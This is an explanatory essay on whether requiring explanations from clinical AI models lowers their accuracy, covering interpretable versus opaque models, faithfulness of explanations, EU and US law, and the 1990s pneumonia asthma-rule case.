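# Does requiring explanations from clinical AI make its outputs worse?

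## What is asked of clinical models, and what could get worse

A learned clinical model is a program that diagnoses, forecasts the course of an illness or recommends treatment, using a rule that a training procedure has fitted to patient data. Some of these rules are short enough to fit on a card, but others consist of millions of numbers inside a neural network. A doctor who could see all of those numbers still could not follow how the network got from a scan to a diagnosis, so researchers call such a network opaque, or a black box. Doctors, patients and legislators have often asked that clinical models come with explanations, and critics have answered that this demand does harm.

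In 2018 David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made the critics' case in an op-ed for Wired, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. Quartz summarised the longer version. Weinberger argued that people who build models by hand limit the variables to a set that a human mind can hold, whereas machine learning can produce models that predict medical conditions accurately but "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand". Requiring such a model to be understandable would therefore mean simplifying it and losing the complexity that made it useful. He proposed that society should decide what it wants a system to optimise and what it will give up in return, and govern the system on those terms. Quartz added that people will want to understand some failures individually, such as the loss of a satellite. Weinberger still held his view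 in a later talk, *Knowing without Understanding* (Weinberger, 2023), whose slides are subtitled "A Defense of Inexplicable AI" and mention the listener's next visit to the doctor.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, was blunter, telling Wired in December 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" for regulators to insist on explanations. He said that people cannot explain most of what they do either, and make up a story if pressed. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports him making the same comparison with a handwritten number, which people and neural networks can both recognise without being able to explain how. In a Twitter post of 20 February 2020, reprinted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, he described a cancer patient who has to choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients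 and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that one should talk about the other 10%. If the training data contained too many white men, the machine's failures might repeatedly affect everyone else. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, a Spanish-language essay from the following year, presents a similar idea in a diagram, in which the preference for a human or a robot depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. Another difficulty with Hinton's example is that it compares a machine with a person and stipulates the ten-point gap. A regulator considering whether to require explanations has to compare an opaque machine with an explained one, and the parties disagree about the size of that gap, if there is one.

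### One patient, three explanations

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complained that many authors declare their models interpretable without justifying the claim. He separated two ideas they had conflated, a model whose workings people can understand and an explanation supplied after the output. Language models have since made a third idea common, in which the model gives its reasons before its answer.

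An imaginary patient, a 68-year-old woman, has a fever and a cough. She has had a chest X-ray, and her doctor wants to know whether she has pneumonia.

The hospital might use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that people can read how it reaches each prediction. For example, a shadow in one lobe of the lung might count four points, a temperature above 38 degrees two points and age over 65 one point, with a total of seven meaning an 80% chance of pneumonia. The doctor can add up the points herself, and that calculation is also the explanation. But a points rule cannot read an X-ray, so somebody has to report the shadow. If a neural network reports it, the design becomes a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named clinical features and then predicts the outcome from those features alone. The doctor can follow how this model gets from the features to the outcome, but not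 how it gets from the X-ray to the features.

The hospital might instead give the whole image to an opaque network, which returns 80%, and then add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction is fixed. For images, this is usually a saliency map, which marks the parts of the X-ray said to have influenced the prediction most. In her case, it colours the lower right lung. Another common method builds a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Gerdes (2024) points out in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* that the imitation can only be partial, since a perfect imitation would duplicate the opaque model.

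The third possibility is a language model that also accepts images. Before answering, it writes that the lower right lung looks denser than the left, that the outline of the heart is clear and that the patient has a fever. This step-by-step text is a chain of thought, and an answer that follows it is a reasons-first output. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can change the answer. If the doctor asks for the answer first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons are a post-hoc explanation, even if they match the chain of thought word for word.

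### Three ways to do harm

Requiring an explanation could make a model's predictions worse, so that it misses more pneumonias. It could leave the prediction unchanged but add a false explanation of it. Or it could lead the doctor to a worse decision than the prediction alone would have. People who argue about whether explanations "make AI worse" often switch between these claims, although evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

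A requirement to use interpretable models could make predictions less accurate. If pneumonia appears on X-rays as textures that no short list of findings captures, a rule limited to the list will miss patients whom the network would have caught. Weinberger raises this worry, and a formal argument about simpler models supports it, but neither settles whether the loss is large in practice. Gerdes observes that more complex models are not always more accurate, that a simple model can do very well on one set of data and fall short on another, and that where two models are equally accurate there is good reason to prefer the simpler one. Even if the points rule is less accurate, an explanation taken from it can hardly misstate how it reached its prediction.

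A post-hoc explanation cannot lower the quality of a prediction, because the model has already made the prediction. The charge of artificial stupidity therefore doesn't apply to a requirement for post-hoc explanations, unless the hospital switches to a model that is easier to explain, in which case it has in effect adopted the stricter requirement. But a post-hoc explanation may be false. Babic and Cohen (2024), a philosopher and a law professor, argue that the prevailing methods often cannot disclose the actual reasons behind an automated decision. They also doubt that these methods can guide people's plans or support judgments of blame.

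When a model writes its reasons before its answer, doing so may make the answer better or worse. The written reasons may also leave out whatever actually determined the answer.

The doctor's decision can get worse under any of the three, though not necessarily for the same reason. A true explanation can mislead her. If she is correctly told that the network relied on the lower right lung, she might stop looking at the rest of the film and miss a nodule at the top. A false explanation doesn't affect her patient if she ignores it. Dekker (2022), in *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, mainly worries that explanations lead clinicians to overrate a model, and calls explainability a distraction from patient safety. Only experiments with clinicians can settle whether explanations make them overrate a model.

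Withholding explanations also has drawbacks. Gerdes discusses a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an accurate but opaque system ranks removing both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her physician does not know why, so he cannot weigh the advice against what he knows of her, and she cannot give informed consent because nobody can tell her the reasons for the operation. Gerdes concludes that a validated system should come with a post-hoc explanation that is useful in the consulting room, even if it is incomplete. She accepts less when the stakes are low, as with an opaque algorithm at a Copenhagen hospital that scores knee osteoarthritis to sort patients whose general practitioners have referred them for an MRI scan.

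The breast cancer case shows clearly why a physician would want reasons, but it gives weaker support for post-hoc explanations as the remedy. If the explanation is false, the woman consents to surgery on grounds that played no part in the recommendation, and she is arguably worse off than a patient who knows that nobody can give her the grounds. Gerdes's argument holds only if the explanation is incomplete rather than false.

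### Measuring the prediction and the explanation

Suppose the opaque network estimates the probability of pneumonia from ten patients' X-rays. For the four patients who turn out to have pneumonia, it gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. For the six who do not, it gives 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The 68-year-old woman is the patient given 0.8.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right at a chosen cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.5, the network labels four patients ill, three of them correctly, and six patients well, five of them correctly, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10.

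The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four ill patients and six well ones make 24 pairs. The ill patients scored 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all six well patients, the one scored 0.6 outranks five, and the one scored 0.3 outranks four. That makes 21 pairs out of 24, an AUC of 0.875.

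Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often patients have the disease. Of all the patients given a probability of 80%, about 80 in every 100 should have it. Ten patients are too few to check this at each probability level, but the overall total matches, since the ten probabilities add up to 4.0 and four patients are ill.

Halving every probability doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays at 0.875. But the network is now badly calibrated, because its probabilities add up to two expected cases when there are four. At the old cut-off, it classifies everyone as healthy, and accuracy falls to 6 out of 10. A study that reported only the AUC would show no difference between the two versions, but a doctor who sees 40% instead of 80% may send her patient home.

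None of these figures bears on faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reports what actually determined the prediction. To get at that, someone has to interfere with the input. The saliency map coloured the lower right lung. A technician blanks out that region, runs the network again, and the probability goes from 0.8 to 0.78. Then she restores the lung and blanks out the letters that the hospital's portable X-ray machine prints in the corner, and the probability drops to 0.35. The network seems to have learned that portable machines go to the bedsides of very sick people. The map was unfaithful, and the prediction was right all the same. The map was also plausible, meaning that it would convince a reader, because the lower right lung is just where a radiologist would look. (The test has a weakness of its own. An X-ray with a blank patch resembles nothing in the training data, and the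 output may move for that reason alone.)

Accuracy, AUC and calibration measure whether a model's predictions get worse, and faithfulness tests check whether its explanations misrepresent how it reached them. Researchers have to measure what doctors do to find out whether decisions get worse.

### What the law asks for

Gerdes cites a Danish survey in which the public's main priority was that a physician be responsible for the treatment, followed by explainability and then testing for discrimination. Legislators have addressed explainability in several ways, often with looser or narrower wording than the debate suggests.

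Dekker remarks that much of the talk about explainable AI goes back to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For sensitive data, which include health data, the exceptions apply only if the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest. Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation"; the right to an explanation appears in recital 71, in the preamble. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

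Lawyers long disputed whether all this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, although the actual profiling had found her not creditworthy. If the Austrian court had the facts right, this is a clear example, though from outside medicine, of a false account of a prediction.

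The Court held that the person concerned may require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse anyone from explaining it. For profiling of this kind, the Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

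For clinical models, the word "actually" matters most. Read literally, it means that an explanation must be faithful to how the model produced its output, so a plausible story is not enough. The judgment does not ban opaque models, and interpretable ones do not automatically comply, since a formula that a statistician can read may still be useless to a patient. The Court suggests a kind of post-hoc explanation that is unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can change the patient's age or temperature, run it again and see whether the output changes. It is much less clear what an informative change to the pixels of an X-ray would be.

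Dekker objects that such duties will give developers less reason to build models, because developers protect their models mainly as trade secrets and would have to disclose how they work. The judgment partly addresses this concern by requiring a firm that claims secrecy to give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

How far this applies to hospitals depends on the word "solely". A doctor who weighs a model's output with everything else she knows is making the decision herself. But in an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it in dealing with a person's contract, in the words of Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that always followed a model's score,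 although *SCHUFA* concerned contracts, not medical care.

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to particular classes of system. Article 13 requires that a high-risk system be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, which here is the hospital. Its staff can interpret an output of 80% if they know how well calibrated the system is and on which kinds of patient it fails, even if they don't know how the network works internally. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 86 comes closest to giving patients a right to an explanation. It lets a person adversely affected by a decision obtain from the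 deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients. Most clinical AI is instead classed as high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, and Article 86 does not apply to it.

Little of this is binding yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Industry had lobbied for devices to be regulated only under the device regulations. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this failed, and only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can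 fall outside the high-risk class. The duties may still be reduced before they apply. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a new Article 2(13), which allows specific requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14, to be limited where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate proposal that would make the device regulations the main regime for clinical AI.

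American law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2016. One condition is that the software must let the clinician "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. In its nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support software, last revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the conditions and recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation.

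Another of the four conditions is that the software must not analyse medical images. The X-ray network is therefore a device in the United States, however well anyone explains it, and the FDA will judge it as one. The review condition matters for software that works from the patient's record, such as a program that suggests an antibiotic from laboratory results and history. If its developer uses a rule that a doctor can check against the chart, the program may reach hospitals without device review. A developer who uses an opaque model for the same job will find it much harder to show that the program meets the condition. The statute doesn't require a simpler model, but it gives developers a reason to choose one. If that model predicts less well, the developer benefits from avoiding device review while patients are worse off.

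## What theory says about the cost of an explanation

Once the network has put the 68-year-old woman's chance of pneumonia at 80%, asking it for an explanation can't change that figure. Requiring an explanation can make the prediction worse only if the requirement takes effect earlier, by leading the developer to pick a simpler form of model, add a readability condition to its training, or have it write out reasons before it answers. Theorists have arguments about all three, and some of those arguments favour the explained model.

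### Fewer models to choose from

Suppose a developer can use any model she likes, and a law then restricts her to models that a clinician can read. She could already have used any of those models before the law, so the law cannot reduce the lowest error she can reach. This is the constraint argument. It uses no facts about medicine, so it cannot be used to calculate how much the law increases that error. The increase is zero if the best model is readable.

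Constraints on training work in much the same way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a procedure in which the computer minimises the share of training cases that a rule gets wrong, plus a penalty for each condition in the rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the computer will give up to one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to make the rule one condition shorter.

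The constraint argument compares the best model on each list, but the developer does not know which model that is. She has records for a limited number of patients, and the model that fits them best may not be best for future patients. Statisticians divide a model's error into three parts. Some error is unavoidable, because patients who look identical in the data can have different outcomes. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model on the list. Estimation error is the further error the developer adds by picking a worse model because her data are limited. Shortening the list can only raise approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it usually lowers estimation error, because fewer models can fit the available records by chance.

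Suppose the best points rule is wrong about 20% of patients and the best neural network about 16%. With 500 patients to learn from, estimation error might add 2 percentage points for the rule and 9 for the network, so the rule would do better, with an error rate of 22% against 25%. Estimation error often shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. If it does here, 50,000 patients would reduce it to 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, and the network would do better, with an error rate of 16.9% against 20.2%.

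*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a formula that shows why measured error is a less reliable guide to true error for the longer list. For N models and n patients, there is a 95% probability that every model's error on those patients is within √((ln N + ln 40) / 2n) of its true error. With 500 patients, that margin is about 10 percentage points for a list of a thousand models and about 27 points for a list of 10³⁰.

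Bounds of this kind describe the worst case, and deep networks do much better than this worst case. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that such networks seem to keep improving on new data as they get deeper, even when they have in effect memorised the training sample, and that this has no widely accepted mathematical explanation. A small data set therefore makes a simple model more likely to outperform a more complex one, but does not guarantee it.

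The developer also has to find a good model on her list, which is hard when the list contains only short rules. CART, a 1984 method that many studies still use to build decision trees, uses rules of thumb to split and prune them and never checks whether a better tree of the same size exists. If CART's tree does badly, there may still be an accurate short tree, so Rudin objects to comparisons between CART and modern deep learning.

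### When many models are about equally good

Leo Breiman, who devised the random forest (an opaque model that combines many decision trees), wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma, and gave medical data as an example. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict mostly disappears once "simple" covers more than linear models and CART decision trees. In a linear model, each extra year of age must add the same amount to the predicted score, and she knows of no healthcare model where that is appropriate. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so the risk can rise with age and then level off, and the curves still fit on a sheet of paper.

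Her main argument starts from Breiman's own observation that many data sets can be fitted by a large number of quite different models that predict about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set, for a given data set and class of models, as all the models whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest in the class. If the best model misclassifies 20% of patients and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 21% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the whole class.

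If a large share of the complex models are good, at least one of the good models is likely to be simple. Semenova and colleagues first show this for an artificial case where the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a set of 526 simple models has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the set needs 5,156 simple models to have that chance.

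In practice, people don't choose simple models at random, so the paper replaces the random draw with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and models that are close together must have similar errors. A Rashomon set large enough to contain several well-separated clusters of models then contains at least one simple model for each cluster. The paper acknowledges that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice. A version of the argument about future patients relies on an assumption that can't be checked, because it involves the models' true error rather than their error on the available data.

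However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rough, indirect test. If several different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model. Semenova and colleagues also fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public data sets. In all of them, training error fell at first and then stayed roughly level as the models became more complex.

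*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects large Rashomon sets to noise, which here means that patients with the same data can have different outcomes. Rudin explains that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by moving to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction perform about equally well. But noise does not guarantee a good simple model for every table of data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds large Rashomon sets in most real tables, but acknowledges that cases with tiny sets are easy to construct.

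Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate computer vision and language, which she calls non-noisy because the input determines the answer, as when a photograph shows a chair. Medical images fit neither description well. An X-ray consists of pixels, like the photograph, but it often can't show for certain whether the patient has pneumonia. This noise isn't enough for the theorem to imply that a simple model would do. The theorem also requires simple models that lie close to the complex ones, and a points rule applied to individual pixels will not come close to a network that can recognise a shadow on a lung.

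Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a simple model within the margin, which may still perform worse. In a screening programme for 100,000 people, a margin of one percentage point could mean 1,000 more wrong results.

Rudin also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Rashomon sets. The constraint argument assumes the data are fixed, but developers can correct data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the records. Because engineers could read the models, they noticed mistakes in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly more than changing the algorithm did. A hospital might benefit similarly if a readable model listed low temperature as a sign of fever and someone discovered that one ward had been recording Celsius and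 another Fahrenheit.

Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, doubts that simplicity can do all this in medicine. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which means using regression models or decision trees, from moderate interpretability, which means building readable parts into a deep network. Where a deep network performs extremely well on a clinical task, he thinks a regression model or a tree is unlikely to match it. Moderate designs are more promising. BagNets, for example, score small patches of an image separately and combine the scores in a simple linear step. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a BagNet performed almost as well as the best networks of its day.

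A BagNet, though, explains less than a points rule does. The doctor can see how much each patch of the X-ray contributed to the result, but not why the network scored a patch as it did. Rudin said in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model, but she added that this depends on a broad definition of interpretability, adapted to the field. If the definition loosens whenever the data get harder, it becomes easier to say that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy, but users learn less about how the model works.

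Grote also points out that the case against a trade-off is empirical, so a new kind of network could refute it by beating the interpretable models on a well-defined task. He still gives interpretable designs a conditional defence, based on how hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and labelling. The constraint argument leaves out these differences because it compares models on a single population of patients. A network that relies on the letters printed by a portable X-ray machine may have the lowest error of any model where it was trained, but fail at a hospital whose machines print no letters. Grote prefers a model that performs consistently across settings to one that does extremely well in some and very badly in others. But a constraint improves stability only if it excludes the misleading clue. A short rule that included "portable machine" would be readable, but it would also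 fail at the second hospital.

### Evidence that nobody can name

A concept bottleneck makes the loss easier to calculate. Because its final step uses only the named findings, two patients with the same findings get the same predicted risk, however different their X-rays look. There is no loss if the findings capture all the information in the X-ray about the disease. Formally, the disease must be independent of the image once the findings are known.

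In this example, patients either have or lack a sign that radiologists can name, and either have or lack a texture that a network can detect but nobody can describe. The four resulting types of patient are equally common. The percentages are the share of each type who have one of two invented diseases.

| Sign | Texture | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 90% | 90% |
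| present | absent | 30% | 60% |
| absent | present | 70% | 40% |
| absent | absent | 10% | 10% |

For disease A, a model that uses both clues should call patients ill when the texture is present and well when it is absent. It is then right for 90%, 70%, 70% and 90% of patients in the four types, an average of 80%. A model restricted to the sign cannot tell the top two rows apart, where the average risk is 60%, or the bottom two, where it is 40%. At best, it can call everyone with the sign ill and everyone else well, which is right 60% of the time, and more data or computing power would not close the 20-point gap.

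For disease B, the model that uses both clues classifies patients as ill when the sign is present. It is correct for 90%, 60%, 60% and 90% of patients in the four types, or 75% overall. The restricted model classifies every patient the same way, so it is also correct 75% of the time. But it gives everyone with the sign a risk of 75% and everyone without it a risk of 25%, while the full model gives each of the four types a different risk. A doctor who uses the restricted model and prescribes antibiotics whenever the risk exceeds 20% would treat everybody, including the quarter of patients whose risk is really 10%.

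A study that reported only accuracy would miss this loss. Calibration would not reveal it either, because 75% of the patients given a risk of 75% do have the disease. The AUC would reveal it, because it falls from 0.825 to 0.75 if ties count as half.

Rudin suggests that if a pattern is important enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find and use it too. For disease A, somebody would first have to turn the texture into a feature that people can recognise. Radiologists had to learn to name the signs they use now, so this is possible, but the bottleneck loses the information until it happens. Grote has a similar worry about a mammography model that compares lesions with learned prototypes. He expects that approach to work for image-based diagnosis, where doctors usually understand the diagnostic criteria well, but is less sure about areas where medical knowledge is less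 advanced.

A bottleneck can also make learning easier. If radiologists have marked the findings on the training images, the network learns from their marks as well as from the diagnoses, and the final step uses only a few numbers. When the training data cover few patients, this may reduce estimation error by more than the missing texture adds to approximation error.

### Reasons written before the answer

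A language model that writes its reasons first still has the whole X-ray as input when it answers, along with the text it has written. So the bottleneck argument doesn't apply, and the text can help or harm only through how the model uses it.

Writing an explanation before the answer can help because a language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes. If the first word has to be the answer, the model has only one round of computation to reach it. If it writes fifty words first, it gets fifty more rounds, and each can build on earlier results. Suppose the 68-year-old woman needs an antibiotic whose dose depends on her kidney function. A common formula estimates this by subtracting her age from 140, multiplying by her weight in kilograms, dividing by 72 times her blood creatinine level, and multiplying by 0.85 because she is a woman. If she weighs 60 kilograms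 and her creatinine is 1.0, the steps give 72, then 4,320, then 60, then 51. A model that writes these numbers down can use each one in the next step.

Theorists have proved that language models can solve a wider range of problems when they write out steps. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey research on models trained to reason at length in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They attribute these models' gains to longer texts rather than deeper computation for each word. They also describe "overthinking", in which redundant reasoning worsens performance, and cite work finding that models that recheck their reasoning mostly confirm the answer they already had.

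Writing out an explanation can make an answer worse because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an answer needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With thirty steps, that falls to about 55%.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the steps also become less reliable as the text gets longer, because the model's attention to the relevant earlier words weakens. They tested models on puzzles that require a sequence of exact moves. Their figures for GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) are consistent with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. At that rate, their formula gives at most a 77% chance of getting ten steps right, and at most 50% for 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the chance for 22 steps would be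 64%. Across twelve models, they estimate that accuracy falls to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps.

But Guo and colleagues apply their theory only to tasks in which one wrong step makes the result wrong, and they say it makes no prediction about approximate or probabilistic reasoning. The kidney formula is exact, though short, and a hospital could avoid the risk by having the model pass the numbers to a calculator. Diagnosis is usually more forgiving. If the model wrongly writes that the outline of the woman's heart is blurred, the fever and the dense lower lung still point towards pneumonia. But the model may also interpret everything else to fit an early mistake, which would make the mistake more harmful than it would be if the ten steps were independent.

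Even with an 82% chance of a sound chain of reasoning, requiring the chain makes the output worse only if the model would have done better without it. If the model would have guessed the kidney figure correctly 30% of the time, requiring it to show its working has helped.

### What experiments should find

If a study finds that adding a post-hoc explanation changed a model's accuracy, AUC or calibration, the researchers must have either altered the model or measured the performance of the clinicians who used it.

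With a few hundred patients and a table of ages, temperatures and laboratory values, an interpretable model should do about as well as an opaque one and may occasionally do better. Any advantage of the opaque model should grow with the number of training patients. Rudin's view also implies a stricter prediction, that wherever several dissimilar algorithms score about the same, a thorough search should find an interpretable model that scores about the same too. Repeated failures of that search would be evidence against her view, but a poor result from CART or plain logistic regression would not.

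On raw images, a points rule should lose a lot of accuracy, while a deep network with readable parts may lose little. A concept bottleneck should lose any useful information that its findings omit. Researchers can check for omissions by giving the final step the X-ray as well as the findings and seeing whether its predictions improve on new patients, although an omission might not show up if there is little training data. If Grote is right about stability, interpretable designs should also lose less accuracy than opaque ones at hospitals whose data weren't used to train them.

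Written reasons should help most when the answer depends on several intermediate results and harm most when the model has to carry out a long exact procedure. When a model can recognise the answer at once, as a dermatologist might with a familiar rash, the extra computation should add little, and any effect would have to come from mistakes in the text. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to ask the same model the same questions with and without written reasons.

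## Interpretable and opaque models compared on the same patients

To test what theory predicts about how much interpretability reduces performance, researchers can train an interpretable and an opaque model on the same patients and compare them on the same new cases. The most cited example is a pneumonia project from the 1990s, in which researchers rejected a neural network after someone read a rule about asthma.

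### The asthma rule

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely stay at home. They had records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom had died. They trained several kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model used findings from the start of the hospital stay to predict whether the patient would die.

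*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a method that produces rules in words. One program searches the records for rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program then picks a set of these rules, taking into account how much worse it is to call a dying patient low-risk than to call a survivor high-risk. When both mistakes counted equally, the chosen rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but they called nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. When calling a dying patient low-risk counted 30 times as much as the other mistake, accuracy fell to 45% but the rules became far more useful. Of the 1,521 patients they called low-risk, 15 died, about the 1% that the project's clinicians were aiming for.

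Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described one of the learned rules two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma.

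A hypothetical example shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die in hospital. The hospital records would include only the 5% rate, so a model trained on them would rank asthmatics among the safest patients to send home, even though 20% of them would die there.

Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although nobody could inspect it to check. The team knew how to deal with asthma, for example by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma variable. They were more worried about patterns they had not thought of. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known. The team therefore chose logistic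 regression, which multiplies each finding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could correct this by changing the asthma weight to zero or a positive number.

### How much accuracy the project gave up

Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression on these patients at about 0.02 in AUC. On the project's second data set the lead was much wider, 0.86 against 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that data set, which covered 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. The models had to predict any "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care.

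The wide gap counts against the view that simple models do best when data are scarce, because the winning network was trained on only 1,601 patients. But unlike the logistic regression, the network was trained to predict several related outcomes at once and to optimize a measure closely tied to the AUC. It also used 196 variables, compared with 102 for the regression. The 0.09 gap therefore reflects both extra engineering and a more complex form of model, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

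On the larger data set, where the asthma rule turned up, even the small lead is uncertain. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on how well they identified low-risk patients, which is what the project needed. For each model, they measured the death rate among the 10% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 60%. At every level, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other, and no model differed significantly from logistic regression. One of the eight used only nine variables and ten adjustable numbers, whereas the network had about 600 adjustable numbers.

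This does not prove that the models were equally good. Death rates were below 1.5% among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, so a difference of one percentage point could mean 7 deaths instead of 20 among 1,300 people sent home. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to establish the differences they saw. Their comparison was also uneven. The researchers who built the logistic regression had used all 14,199 patients, including the test patients, in the first round of choosing its variables, which may have made its results look better than they should have. The network received all 46 variables, but the team mostly trained it with typical settings instead of searching for the best ones.

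The case is therefore weak evidence that interpretable models predict worse, and better evidence that people can repair them. The rules and the logistic regression had both learned the error, but their interpretability allowed somebody to notice it. Even so, people could read the rule-based models only one rule at a time, because each combined the votes of between 90 and 427 rules.

Cooper and colleagues had also written that their approach required a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital to have a very low risk at home too. Asthmatic patients break that assumption. A doctor could have thought of them without reading any model, or a suitable performance test might have revealed the problem, but the question actually arose from the rule.

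### Curves that add up

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but just as easy to edit. It is a generalised additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of variables. For a patient with findings x₁, x₂ and so on, the model calculates

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. The starting value, b, is the same for everyone. A person can view each f with one variable as a curve and each f with two variables as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no grids.

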